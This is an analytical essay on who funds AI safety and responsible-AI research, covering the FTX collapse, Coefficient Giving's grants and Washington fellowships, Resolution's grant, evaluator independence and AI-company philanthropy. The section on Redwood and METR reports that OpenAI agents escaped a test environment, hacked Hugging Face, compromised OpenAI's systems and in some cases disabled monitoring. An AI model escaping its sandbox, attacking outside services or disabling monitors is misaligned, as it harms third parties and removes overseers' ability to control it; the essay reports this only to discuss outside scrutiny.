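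A committee of experts from inside and outside the institute judged the first applications and in July picked four postdocs, whose projects appear in ISTA's *Camp Donation* (2026). One will develop ways for AI systems to learn from sensitive data without exposing it. Another will work on correcting unsafe or unfair decisions while a system is running. A third will study which parts of a large model are needed for a particular task, which could make models easier to understand and cheaper to run. The last will test whether biologists can trust the confidence scores that come with AI predictions of protein structures.

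The researchers and their groups seem to have chosen these topics, and the committee selected from them. Nothing suggests that Camp was involved. But all four projects are technical, which was predictable once the money went to an institute for the natural sciences, mathematics and computing. Uber's software assigns work to drivers and sets their pay, so the effects of such systems on workers would have been an obvious subject for a responsible AI programme. A law school or sociology department would have been more likely to propose it. ISTA's choice of projects is little evidence of whether Camp wanted to avoid the subject, because the institute would probably have chosen similar projects with anyone's money.

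It's also unclear how much of the research would have happened without the gift. The postdocs work in established ISTA groups, and some might have pursued similar questions with other funding. The programme plans three annual calls, so ISTA could get some evidence by comparing what its groups proposed before and after the gift.

Mellon's support for Emory University shows the same effect at a different kind of institution. Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026) describes a network of universities and community groups in Atlanta that puts humanities scholars at the centre of AI research. Mellon had given it $1.3 million in 2023. Its work includes courses, public talks and a data set of unlawful evictions built with a housing campaign, any of which would be surprising in ISTA's programme. The network also passed on more than $150,000,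 about 12% of Mellon's first award, as small grants for community projects. These grants gave people outside the university a better chance of choosing the question.

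## AI safety and policy organisations and their funders: case histories

A responsible AI institute can usually apply to several foundations, though some of them now coordinate their giving. Most AI safety groups have depended heavily on Coefficient Giving. In 2022 they briefly had a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, but FTX failed that November and some groups lost money their plans depended on.

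### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and his associates made grants to AI organisations and also invested in them. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count that they had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. That total overstates their giving, because $500 million of it was an investment in Anthropic. The rest averages roughly $400,000 per organisation.

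The Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, close to the $32 million that the 2023 overview of the field counted for 2022. The $32 million was more than a quarter of what the four main funders gave that year.

Some grantees never received what the fund had promised them. One PhD candidate told Reuters he had to drop out of a programme in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Students often have only one source of income, whereas an institute that loses a grant can delay hiring or ask another donor for temporary funding.

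Grantees who had already been paid worried that they would have to return the money. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company try to recover payments it made in the 90 days before it filed, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. A second kind of claim covers payments from the previous two years, but it is harder to prove because it concerns money that the company moved out of its creditors' reach. The Future Fund opened in 2022, so all its grants fell within the two years.

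In February 2023 FTX told people who had received its payments to return them by the end of the month. The request didn't mention the Future Fund, so the fund's grantees had to guess whether it applied to them. The estate had until November 2024 to sue. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* advised that after that date grantees should be safe if nobody had filed a complaint against them and they hadn't agreed to extend the deadline. For two years a cautious director had reason to keep some of the money in reserve instead of hiring people, so the threat of a lawsuit could hold back research even at organisations that never had to repay anything.

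The estate did want to look into FTX's payments to at least one large recipient, the Center for AI Safety, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*. In a statement preserved by Longterm Wiki, the Alignment Research Center, which had received $1.25 million, said that the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would return the money. Returning a grant was easier for a group with other donors than for one that had already spent the money on salaries.

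Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, filled part of the gap. It invited grantees who had lost out to apply for help, and recorded $753,162 for individuals who needed to change their career plans. That is only about 2% of the $32 million, but it excludes the programme's grants to organisations, which appear separately in Coefficient's records, so the total value of the rescue is unclear. The rescue meant that people who had found an alternative to the field's largest funder were now applying to that funder again.

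### Policy staff in Washington

Coefficient Giving's influence in Washington began well before FTX. In January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm and later became head of RAND. CSET collects data on AI investment, computer chips and government policy for officials, researchers and journalists to use. The guaranteed funding let CSET hire analysts before it had a track record.

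Coefficient also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellowships place people who understand new technologies in government offices and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of these placements. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised it for Fortune and agreed with its critics. By this account, Coefficient was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one. A fourth fellow had come directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just announced a plan to license AI developers. Other fellows worked at the departments of defence, homeland security and state, and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

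The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that, according to Lazzaro, allows nonprofits to cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. It was also probably cheap compared with corporate lobbying. If fifteen fellows cost $150,000 each, the programme would have spent $2.25 million a year, whereas Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

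Politico's sources made two accusations that are not entirely consistent. One was that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now. The other was that the fellows had a conflict of interest because their funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the second accusation more strongly, objecting that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress to help write the industry's rules. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated this criticism in 2025.

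Coefficient Giving does have personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it and later directed its AI strategy, is married to Anthropic's president. METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile of him as a former adviser, discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through this marriage. But the fellows' salaries came from a philanthropic fortune made at Facebook, so it is misleading to call them the AI industry's staff. The people awarding Coefficient's grants could still favour the companies if they had friends and relatives there. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff have close personal ties to communities that benefit from its grants.

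Lazzaro quotes no reply from Coefficient or Horizon. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a report by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge that encourages donors to support the programme, draws on interviews with fellows. They said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. Everyone who had finished a fellowship by then was still working in policy or public service. That could be because the fellowships change careers, or because Horizon is good at picking people who wanted such careers anyway. Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge.

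Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, answered a later version of the second charge in an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, adding that he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. His answer is reasonable given that Coefficient funds some of the same work as OpenAI's foundation, though Karnofsky's case shows that some of Coefficient's leaders did have a personal stake.

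Some people sympathetic to effective altruism had nearly the opposite worry to Politico's. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* thought it fair to question funders who try to work from inside AI companies, and cited the campaigner Holly Elmore's complaint that many institutions in the movement won't pay for public campaigns to pause AI because they fear losing influence. If Elmore is right, the funder's failure to support such campaigns may have mattered as much as the people it placed.

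### Access and effects on law

Coefficient's money bought access, because people it paid for worked beside the officials who were writing AI policy. But the placements don't show that the fellows changed any law. A senator who accepts an AI fellow is probably already interested in AI, and the senator still decides what to propose. Blumenthal's licensing plan would have put a new burden on AI companies, which counts against the claim that fellows were protecting them, but a licence can also help large companies by keeping out small ones. We can therefore infer little from a fellow's presence alone. To say what the fellow contributed, we'd need the drafts, or at least an account from the people who wrote them.

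Matheny came closer to claiming an effect on policy when he told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. RAND receives grants from Coefficient, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, so his statement is the best evidence that the funder's network affected government policy.

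The claim still comes from a chief executive telling his own staff that their work mattered. "Informed" could mean that officials copied RAND's proposals or only that they read a paper. Both examples were executive actions rather than laws. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office, so whatever RAND had contributed to it lasted less than fifteen months.

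A more convincing test would compare congressional offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one but didn't get one, looking at the bills, amendments and hearing questions each produced afterwards. Horizon presumably knows which offices asked. With about a dozen fellows a year, the comparison would be rough, but still better than counting names on a staff list.

Political attacks continued into 2026 without settling the matter. In July, Lance Gooden, a Republican congressman from Texas, asked the Justice Department to look into foreign-linked money in debates about AI (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). He cited a think tank's report that covered, among other things, Chinese and Russian state media that oppose American AI infrastructure. This accusation of secret foreign influence differs from the one against Horizon, and a request for an inquiry doesn't show that it is true. In September,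 *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) repeated the older charge that organisations warning about AI have backing from people close to Anthropic.

### What Good Ventures can't fund well

Coefficient Giving has been fairly open about the limits of relying on Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In October 2025 it said that Good Ventures might be the wrong funder for certain conservative groups, even if their AI policy work could do a lot of good. It didn't say which groups or why. Moskovitz has been a major donor to Democrats, so a conservative group might lose credibility with its own side by taking his money. He may also not want to fund such groups.

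Coefficient argues more broadly that the source of money matters more in policy than in, say, malaria prevention. A bed net works equally well whoever paid for it, but legislators often want to know who paid for a think tank's report. Right-of-centre groups therefore benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. A single American foundation can't meet all these needs, however much it has to spend.

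Coefficient tries to get around this by advising other donors, including more than 20 individuals who give significant amounts to AI safety. In policy, it usually helps them give under their own names rather than creating one central fund. It says the grants it can recommend to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make. Coefficient has a reason to say this because it is looking for donors, but it is also admitting that its main source of money is badly suited to some of the best opportunities.

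Coefficient's advice to other donors solves only part of the problem. A Republican donor who supports a conservative think tank on Coefficient's recommendation gives it a funder its audience trusts, and may make it easier for the think tank to survive if Good Ventures withdraws. But Coefficient's advisers would still have chosen the think tank, and a group they had overlooked or disliked would be no better off. Coefficient seems to recognise this, because it has welcomed the independent advice that Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund give to donors.

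Money from an AI company can also pay for conservative advocacy. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic is a major donor to the group. A project like this can hire conservative staff, make conservative arguments and avoid any association with Moskovitz, but its opponents can point out that one of its backers has a commercial interest in AI rules. Crozier's article appeared in the same conservative newspaper two months later.

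### From slow to fast

A dominant funder can also hold back a field by changing its mind late, as Coefficient admits it did with technical safety research. Some of the research it now funds could presumably have started earlier if an equally large funder had disagreed.

Coefficient Giving has since become much faster at making grants. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for work on global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its grantmakers also encourage organisations they favour to propose larger budgets, for computing power or higher salaries.

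All this helps applicants who would otherwise wait months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, for example, take six to eight months. But it also means that very few people decide on some very large grants, and that a grantee's plans for growth may partly be the funder's idea. Coefficient says it is "especially proud" of cases in which its staff encouraged grantees to bring it bigger plans. Here a funder openly describes influencing its grantees' agendas, although the influence is more on how much an organisation does than on what it studies.

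### Resolution's conditional grant

The largest result of the change is a grant to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving and established in June 2026 to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Resolution announced the grant that July, and Berger called it Coefficient's biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit.

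Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Resolution didn't publish the hiring targets or say who decides whether it has met them. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

This is a conditional grant but not a matching grant, because Resolution can earn the $52 million without finding another donor. Under the actual terms, it can get up to $160 million, all from Coefficient. If Coefficient had instead offered the $52 million as a 1x match, Resolution would have had to raise $52 million elsewhere to receive the full match. It would then have had $212 million, with 75% coming from Coefficient. If Resolution met no part of the condition, it would have $108 million in either case.

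| | Actual terms | Invented 1x match |
|---|---|---|
| What releases the $52 million | Hiring and computing needs | $52 million from other donors |
| Total if Resolution meets the condition in full | $160 million | $212 million |
| Coefficient's share of that total | 100% | 75% |
| What the condition tests | Whether Resolution can use the money | Whether other donors want to support it |

The match might have been a bad idea, even though it looks better in the table. Fifty-two million dollars is nearly a third of what all the other AI safety funders in Manifund's list gave in 2025. Resolution's leaders could have spent their first year fundraising, and any money they raised might otherwise have gone to other AI safety groups. A condition based on hiring is more useful to a funder who mainly doubts whether a new organisation can grow that fast. It keeps money from sitting idle if recruitment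 goes badly. But unlike a match, it could tempt Resolution to hire people it would otherwise have turned down.

Resolution says that Coefficient will initially be its only funder, and that it hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown results. Nine months earlier, however, Coefficient said that many of its top grantees wanted no single source to provide more than a minority of their money. The difference may be that policy groups need independent backers to be persuasive, whereas a technical result is equally valid whoever pays for it. Resolution's choice of problems and its survival could still depend on its funder.

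The base grant also includes a small budget for Resolution to make its own grants for outside alignment research and for shared services that researchers rely on. Some researchers who have never applied to Coefficient will therefore get its money through Resolution, although they will have a different group of people to persuade.

### Redwood, METR and OpenAI's permission

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Coefficient had granted Redwood $36,566,000 the previous November, so philanthropy was paying for a large part of the outside scrutiny of a leading AI company.

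Coefficient had supported Redwood almost from the beginning. Open Philanthropy recommended four early grants totalling $9.42 million and a later one of $10.7 million over 18 months. Both sums were general support, which Redwood could spend as it liked. The $36.6 million grant was for research on named subjects, according to TNW, but Redwood had pioneered those subjects. After the investigation, Coefficient staff recommended more than $70 million over another two years. Together these grants come to at least $126 million.

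Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He argued that governments move too slowly and have had trouble keeping staff at their AI safety institutes, while companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Philanthropy can train people whom regulators might later hire. This is a good argument for someone other than OpenAI to pay the investigators, but it doesn't show how free they were once they arrived.

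METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about OpenAI's role in the investigation. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra spent six days at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was working for METR under contract. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates and the questions they could investigate, supplied the data, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. They also stated whether any redactions had affected what readers needed to know.

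The investigation's scope was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says OpenAI's limits began on 26 June, but nearly all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agents had been misusing shared systems in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary with the same title that those events were out of scope. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope. The investigators could therefore describe how the agents behaved but couldn't judge how well the company had handled them.

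OpenAI did loosen one limit. It had planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. METR thought this greatly strengthened the report. The invitations are some evidence that OpenAI wanted a proper account of the events it had agreed to open up, though it could still have preferred to keep other events closed.

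METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. In a footnote, the investigators say they were aware that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI's future cooperation mattered to them without OpenAI having to pay or threaten them. Researchers who study funding rarely get such a direct admission, though this one concerns access rather than money.

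Readers disagreed about how to describe *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One commenter said that no other industry would call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it, stop providing free access or leave METR out next time. The commenter praised the researchers and blamed OpenAI's terms. Others complained that the team was far too small and had to rely on OpenAI's own models to read the enormous records. Another reader thought the report was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's version.

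The last view seems right to me as a comparison with what came before. 

According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had earlier asked people not to call its work on GPT-4 and Claude audits, because confidentiality agreements gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. In 2026 it published a 91-page report. That is progress, but it falls well short of the model one commenter proposed, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, which can investigate without an airline's invitation.

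### What investigators accept from AI companies

METR has the strictest funding rules. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies, a rule it repeats in METR's *Why donate?*. Its earlier policy was looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding.

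METR's published list of supporters doesn't include Coefficient. It names the Audacious Project, which gathers donors for large projects, along with foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute, and several pooled funds. METR also earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It has so many backers that no foundation on the list could easily close it by withdrawing its support. METR does have personal, non-financial ties to Coefficient's circle, since Cotra used to work on AI grants at Coefficient and Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser.

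Redwood took no payment for the OpenAI investigation either, and says this is its standard policy for such work. It also advises companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, on handling risks from their systems. Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* doesn't state whether the companies pay for this advice. Unlike METR, Apollo Research, another evaluator of AI models that began as a nonprofit, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price.

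Under its published norms, Apollo Research won't accept work if payment depends on the result. It also turns down other grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

| Organisation | Payment from AI companies | Free model access | Other ties and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Yes, a significant amount | Refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies |
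| Redwood Research | None for the OpenAI investigation; not stated for advice | Yes, in the OpenAI investigation | Advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for market rates | Not stated | Refuses other grants and investments from companies it evaluates |

Apollo's approach resembles financial auditing, in which the company under examination pays the auditor. It could support more evaluators without using charitable money, but an evaluator that depends on future contracts has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids that problem, but it still needs companies to invite it back. Neither can examine a company's internal systems without the company's consent unless the law requires the company to cooperate.

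Despite these ties, Redwood is evidently willing to criticise companies it works with. Its staff have questioned whether OpenAI is properly handling agents that disable monitoring, and have said they don't know whether Google DeepMind, which Redwood advises, deliberately trains its models on their written reasoning. But readers can't tell from the published criticism what Redwood left out, and the footnote in the Hugging Face report suggests that investigators do sometimes consider whether a sentence will hurt their chances of being invited back.

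## Arguments over concentrated funding and new money from AI companies

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the money for AI safety, so few groups in the field have as many backers as METR. Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argued in 2026 that this concentration is unhealthy and that people with new AI fortunes have a rare chance to change it. But their fortunes are mostly shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so using their money to reduce the field's reliance on one donor could make it more dependent on the companies it studies.

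### Two funders or one twice as big

Lewars asks readers to imagine two versions of 2027, one in which Coefficient is twice its present size and another in which there are two Coefficients, each of the present size. Total spending is the same in both, but Lewars would choose the second. He compares the current situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer.

Lewars judges a field's health by whether anyone else could become a group's majority funder if its current one withdrew. He thinks nobody could for many groups funded by Coefficient or GiveWell. Global health seems to have a wider range of funders, but he doesn't count Coefficient and GiveWell as independent because Coefficient gives much of its global health money on GiveWell's advice.

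Lewars founded Ultra Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and manages a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year. He would like the fund to give $50 million or more. Both could grow if donors took his advice. He discloses this interest and tells readers to discount his views accordingly.

His first worry is how dependence on one large funder affects grantees. One programme officer, working with incomplete information, can decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. This is one adviser's recollection, but grant databases don't record that kind of guessing. A second large funder would give grantees another place to seek money, provided it sometimes reached different conclusions.

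New money from AI companies might not solve the problems of concentrated funding, because experienced grantmakers are scarce and a new foundation would probably hire from existing ones. TNW reported that the OpenAI Foundation has already hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI and disease, and that Alexander Berger told Semafor the two organisations compare notes. New foundations could therefore inherit Coefficient's blind spots. Lewars replies that many able people work elsewhere, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. This is a better answer for global health than for AI safety, where a grantmaker may have to judge a proposal for detecting deception in a language model.

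Lewars also worries that a scandal or a fall in one fortune could damage a whole field, as the FTX collapse did on a smaller scale. A second funder protects against this only if its money comes from a different source. Two foundations that both held Anthropic shares could run short at the same time, even if they had separate staff.

A large funder may also be bad at making small grants. Vetting that makes sense for a $100 million grant is too slow for a $100,000 grant to a new group with a few months' money left. Lewars says small organisations have complained of long waits at GiveWell. He would prefer some funders to specialise in new groups, others to help them grow, and the largest to take over once a group has proved itself.

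The usual objection is that separate investigations by several funders waste effort. If investigating any applicant costs $25,000 in staff time, a second investigation adds little to the cost of a $30 million grant, but two investigations of a $100,000 grant cost half as much as the group receives. Duplication is therefore most expensive, relative to grant size, for the small grants that Lewars thinks big funders handle badly. Funders also have to talk to each other to avoid paying for the same thing twice, although proportional splitting of the kind Lightcone Commons offers could help.

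Finally, a dominant funder affects which ideas other donors consider. Smaller donors with little time often follow its evaluations, so if it never investigates an idea, perhaps no other donor will.

Warren Buffett is the best-known donor to have chosen an existing foundation over building his own. In 2006 he pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation, and many people admired him for putting results before ego. Lewars considers this a cautionary tale. Buffett has since left the foundation out of his estate plans and, in 2026, out of his mid-year gifts. Still, he avoided the cost of building a second Gates Foundation for nearly twenty years, and nobody knows whether his own would have been effective.

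The most practical argument for new funders is that existing ones may not be able to spend the new money from AI fortunes. Forecasts of that giving run to $37 billion a year or more. In 2025 GiveWell directed $418 million and Coefficient more than $1 billion. Lewars doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, which would put their combined limit at about $2.8 billion. Coefficient expects to reach $2 billion in 2026, but TNW reports that it called the increase a one-off surge. If the forecasts are anywhere near right, even someone who prefers one big funder would need others to spend the money.

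### The unilateralist's curse

Having more funders also raises the chance that one of them will make a bad grant. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides what happens. If nine foundations reject a project because it might reveal how to disable a model's safeguards, but a tenth underestimates the danger and funds it, the project goes ahead.

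If each of n funders judges a harmful project independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly backing it, the chance that they all turn it down is 0.95ⁿ. The chance that at least one backs it is therefore 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% with ten funders.

That calculation leaves out the chance that funders reject good projects. Having more funders makes it less likely that all of them will reject the same good project. The table adds a hypothetical 30% chance that each funder rejects a good project. It also gives the chance that at least two funders back the harmful project.

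| Independent funders | At least one backs the harmful project | At least two back it | All reject the good project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | not possible | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 5 | 23% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% | less than 0.1% |
| 15 | 54% | 17% | less than 0.1% |

Lewars thinks AI money would create fewer than fifteen funders comparable to the largest ones today. With fifteen, the unilateralist's curse is still serious if they ignore one another. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016) recommends that people who could act alone give weight to what the others think, but it doesn't recommend giving one person all the power. Lewars points out that a lone funder has no equal who could talk it out of a mistake.

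If five funders agreed that a risky project needed support from two of them, they would back the harmful project 2% of the time, compared with 5% for a single funder, and would fail to fund the good one 3% of the time, compared with 30%. This rule would slow funding down, so it makes most sense for projects that nobody could undo, such as publishing a method for misusing a model. A bad training course wastes money, but its funders can stop paying for it.

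These figures all assume that the funders' mistakes are independent. If the funders all hired from the same circle and read the same evaluations, ten of them would behave more like one. The risk of backing the harmful project would fall towards 5%, but the risk of missing the good one would rise towards 30%. So the objection that new funders would all think alike weakens the objection that having more of them would bring on the unilateralist's curse, and vice versa.

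### What gives a foundation the right?

Splitting Coefficient in two would still leave unelected people deciding how to spend large sums on public questions. The political theorist Rob Reich examined this objection in *Just Giving* (2018). A company that treats its customers badly may lose them, and voters can remove a politician, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. Its grantees want more money, so they have little reason to tell it when it's wrong. The public also pays for some of its giving through tax relief. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax for each dollar given, taxpayers cover $35 million of a $100 million gift, but the donor decides where all of it goes.

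Reich nevertheless thinks foundations can be justified in a democracy if they run long experiments that governments and companies avoid. Officials face the next election and companies need a return, but a foundation can wait decades to learn whether something works. If it does, a government can adopt it through the normal democratic process.

Redwood's work fits Reich's defence well, since the UK government now does similar research itself. Coefficient also started paying for AI safety research years before most politicians took an interest. Other grants fit the defence less well. An experiment is useful to the public only if somebody can learn from it, and the people who ran the 2017 Ethics and Governance of AI Fund never wrote down how its grants were supposed to lead to change. Fellowships in Congress also fit less well, because the fellows help with current legislation before voters can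 judge the results.

Some of Reich's fellow theorists think good results aren't enough. Emma Saunders-Hastings argued in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that even useful gifts can put donors in charge of people who should be their equals. In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022), Theodore Lechterman objected that private donors can take over decisions that citizens should make together. Defenders of private giving object to Reich's argument for a different reason. They say that money a government chooses not to tax still belongs to the person who earned it, so calling the tax relief a public subsidy assumes what Reich needs to prove.

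The new wealth of AI company staff has made this argument more heated. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) accuses effective altruists of thinking they know better than everyone else where their money should go. The complaint would apply to most philanthropists, and if foundations didn't fund scrutiny of AI, AI companies might be left to scrutinise themselves, which is no more democratic. Having several funders with different politics would at least make it harder for one person's views to determine what gets studied.

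### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Headlines tend to add together promises, transferred shares and money that charities can spend. The differences matter a great deal for Anthropic, as the table shows. Its share values are based on the $83 offer price, and its figures come from Canelakes, whose report relies partly on TechCrunch's estimates of the employee pledges and match.

| Money | Stage reached | Value |
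|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | A promise they can withdraw | $112 billion |
| Employees' pledged shares | Pledged, with many still under sale restrictions | about $20 billion |
| Company match on those shares | Depends on the employee pledges | about $46 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | Shares moved to a company that Anthropic owns | $70 billion |
| Four giving programmes Anthropic has announced | Committed, with little detail on payments so far | $600 million |

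The programmes in the last row are worth about a quarter of 1% of the combined value of the rows above. They consist of $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $200 million with the Gates Foundation, $150 million to place early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first could support responsible AI research, but none of the four is mainly for testing Anthropic's models or holding the company to account.

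According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. At $83 each, these are worth $140 billion, which makes the 80% pledge worth $112 billion. Less than a month before the offering, the pledge was worth $79 billion at the latest private price, and the founders did not increase it in the meantime.

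Anthropic's stock-market filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money or when. The founders also face limits on selling their shares for up to a year, though they may be able to sell some after about 180 days. Most other holders have to wait up to 180 days. Precedent is not encouraging either. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

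The founders could give away most of their Anthropic shares without giving up control. Their jointly owned company gets 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each founder can stay in it by keeping just 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering. A separate trust limits this power by appointing most of Anthropic's board. But a foundation that received a founder's shares could still end up criticising a company that the founder helped to run.

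Employees have more generous terms than donors in an ordinary match. Anthropic's job listings once offered to match donations of up to half of an employee's share grant at three to one. Later listings offered one to one on up to a quarter. Staff who joined under the old terms appear to have kept them. For a share grant worth $1 million, the difference is large:

| Terms | Most the company will match | Company adds | Charity receives |
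|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier hire, 3:1 on up to half | $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Later hire, 1:1 on up to a quarter | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |

Under the earlier terms, an employee directs four dollars for each dollar they give. The match therefore increases the influence of early staff in particular, and their views may be quite similar. Shultz cites reports that some of them plan to support groups close to effective altruism. TechCrunch put employees' pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion when the shares traded near $95. That is about $2.30 for each dollar pledged, which suggests that most of the pledged money qualifies for the higher rate.

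About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the match, but nobody has published evidence of how much they would have given without it. Other shareholders bear some of the cost because the company gives away new or existing stock. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense for its giving.

Anthropic pays its match in Class N stock. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes these shares as having the same economic rights as ordinary shares but generally no votes. A charity that held them would gain if Anthropic's share price rose, but it generally couldn't vote on how the company acts.

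### The Public Benefit Fund

The Public Benefit Fund is further along because Anthropic has already given it 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. It is also the least independent of the three channels. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes it as a wholly owned company rather than a charity, which lets it combine different kinds of giving. Anthropic suggests the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers affected by AI. Anthropic won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

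Independent safety groups can't count on this money. Anthropic says research on AI safety and on how models work belongs inside the company because it also has commercial value. The fund has not yet announced a timetable for grants and has said little about who will choose them.

The board can add another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline was the offer price. If the shares rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added the 2%, the fund's value would more than double, from $70 billion to about $148 billion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week of listing. By 4 December they stood about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

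### The OpenAI Foundation's money and terms

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. In May, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued that stake at $220 billion. In October, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued it at about $130 billion. For a 26% stake, the May figure implies that OpenAI is worth about $850 billion and the October figure implies $500 billion, so Olson may have used an old valuation.

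The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, which is less than 1% of its stake on either valuation. Unlike Anthropic's founders, it already makes many grants. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, after a similar $50 million fund in 2025. The money goes to community services, arts organisations and journalism. One group is exploring AI tools to help New York renters understand eviction, and a jazz workshop in Nashville wants to make its concert recordings searchable.

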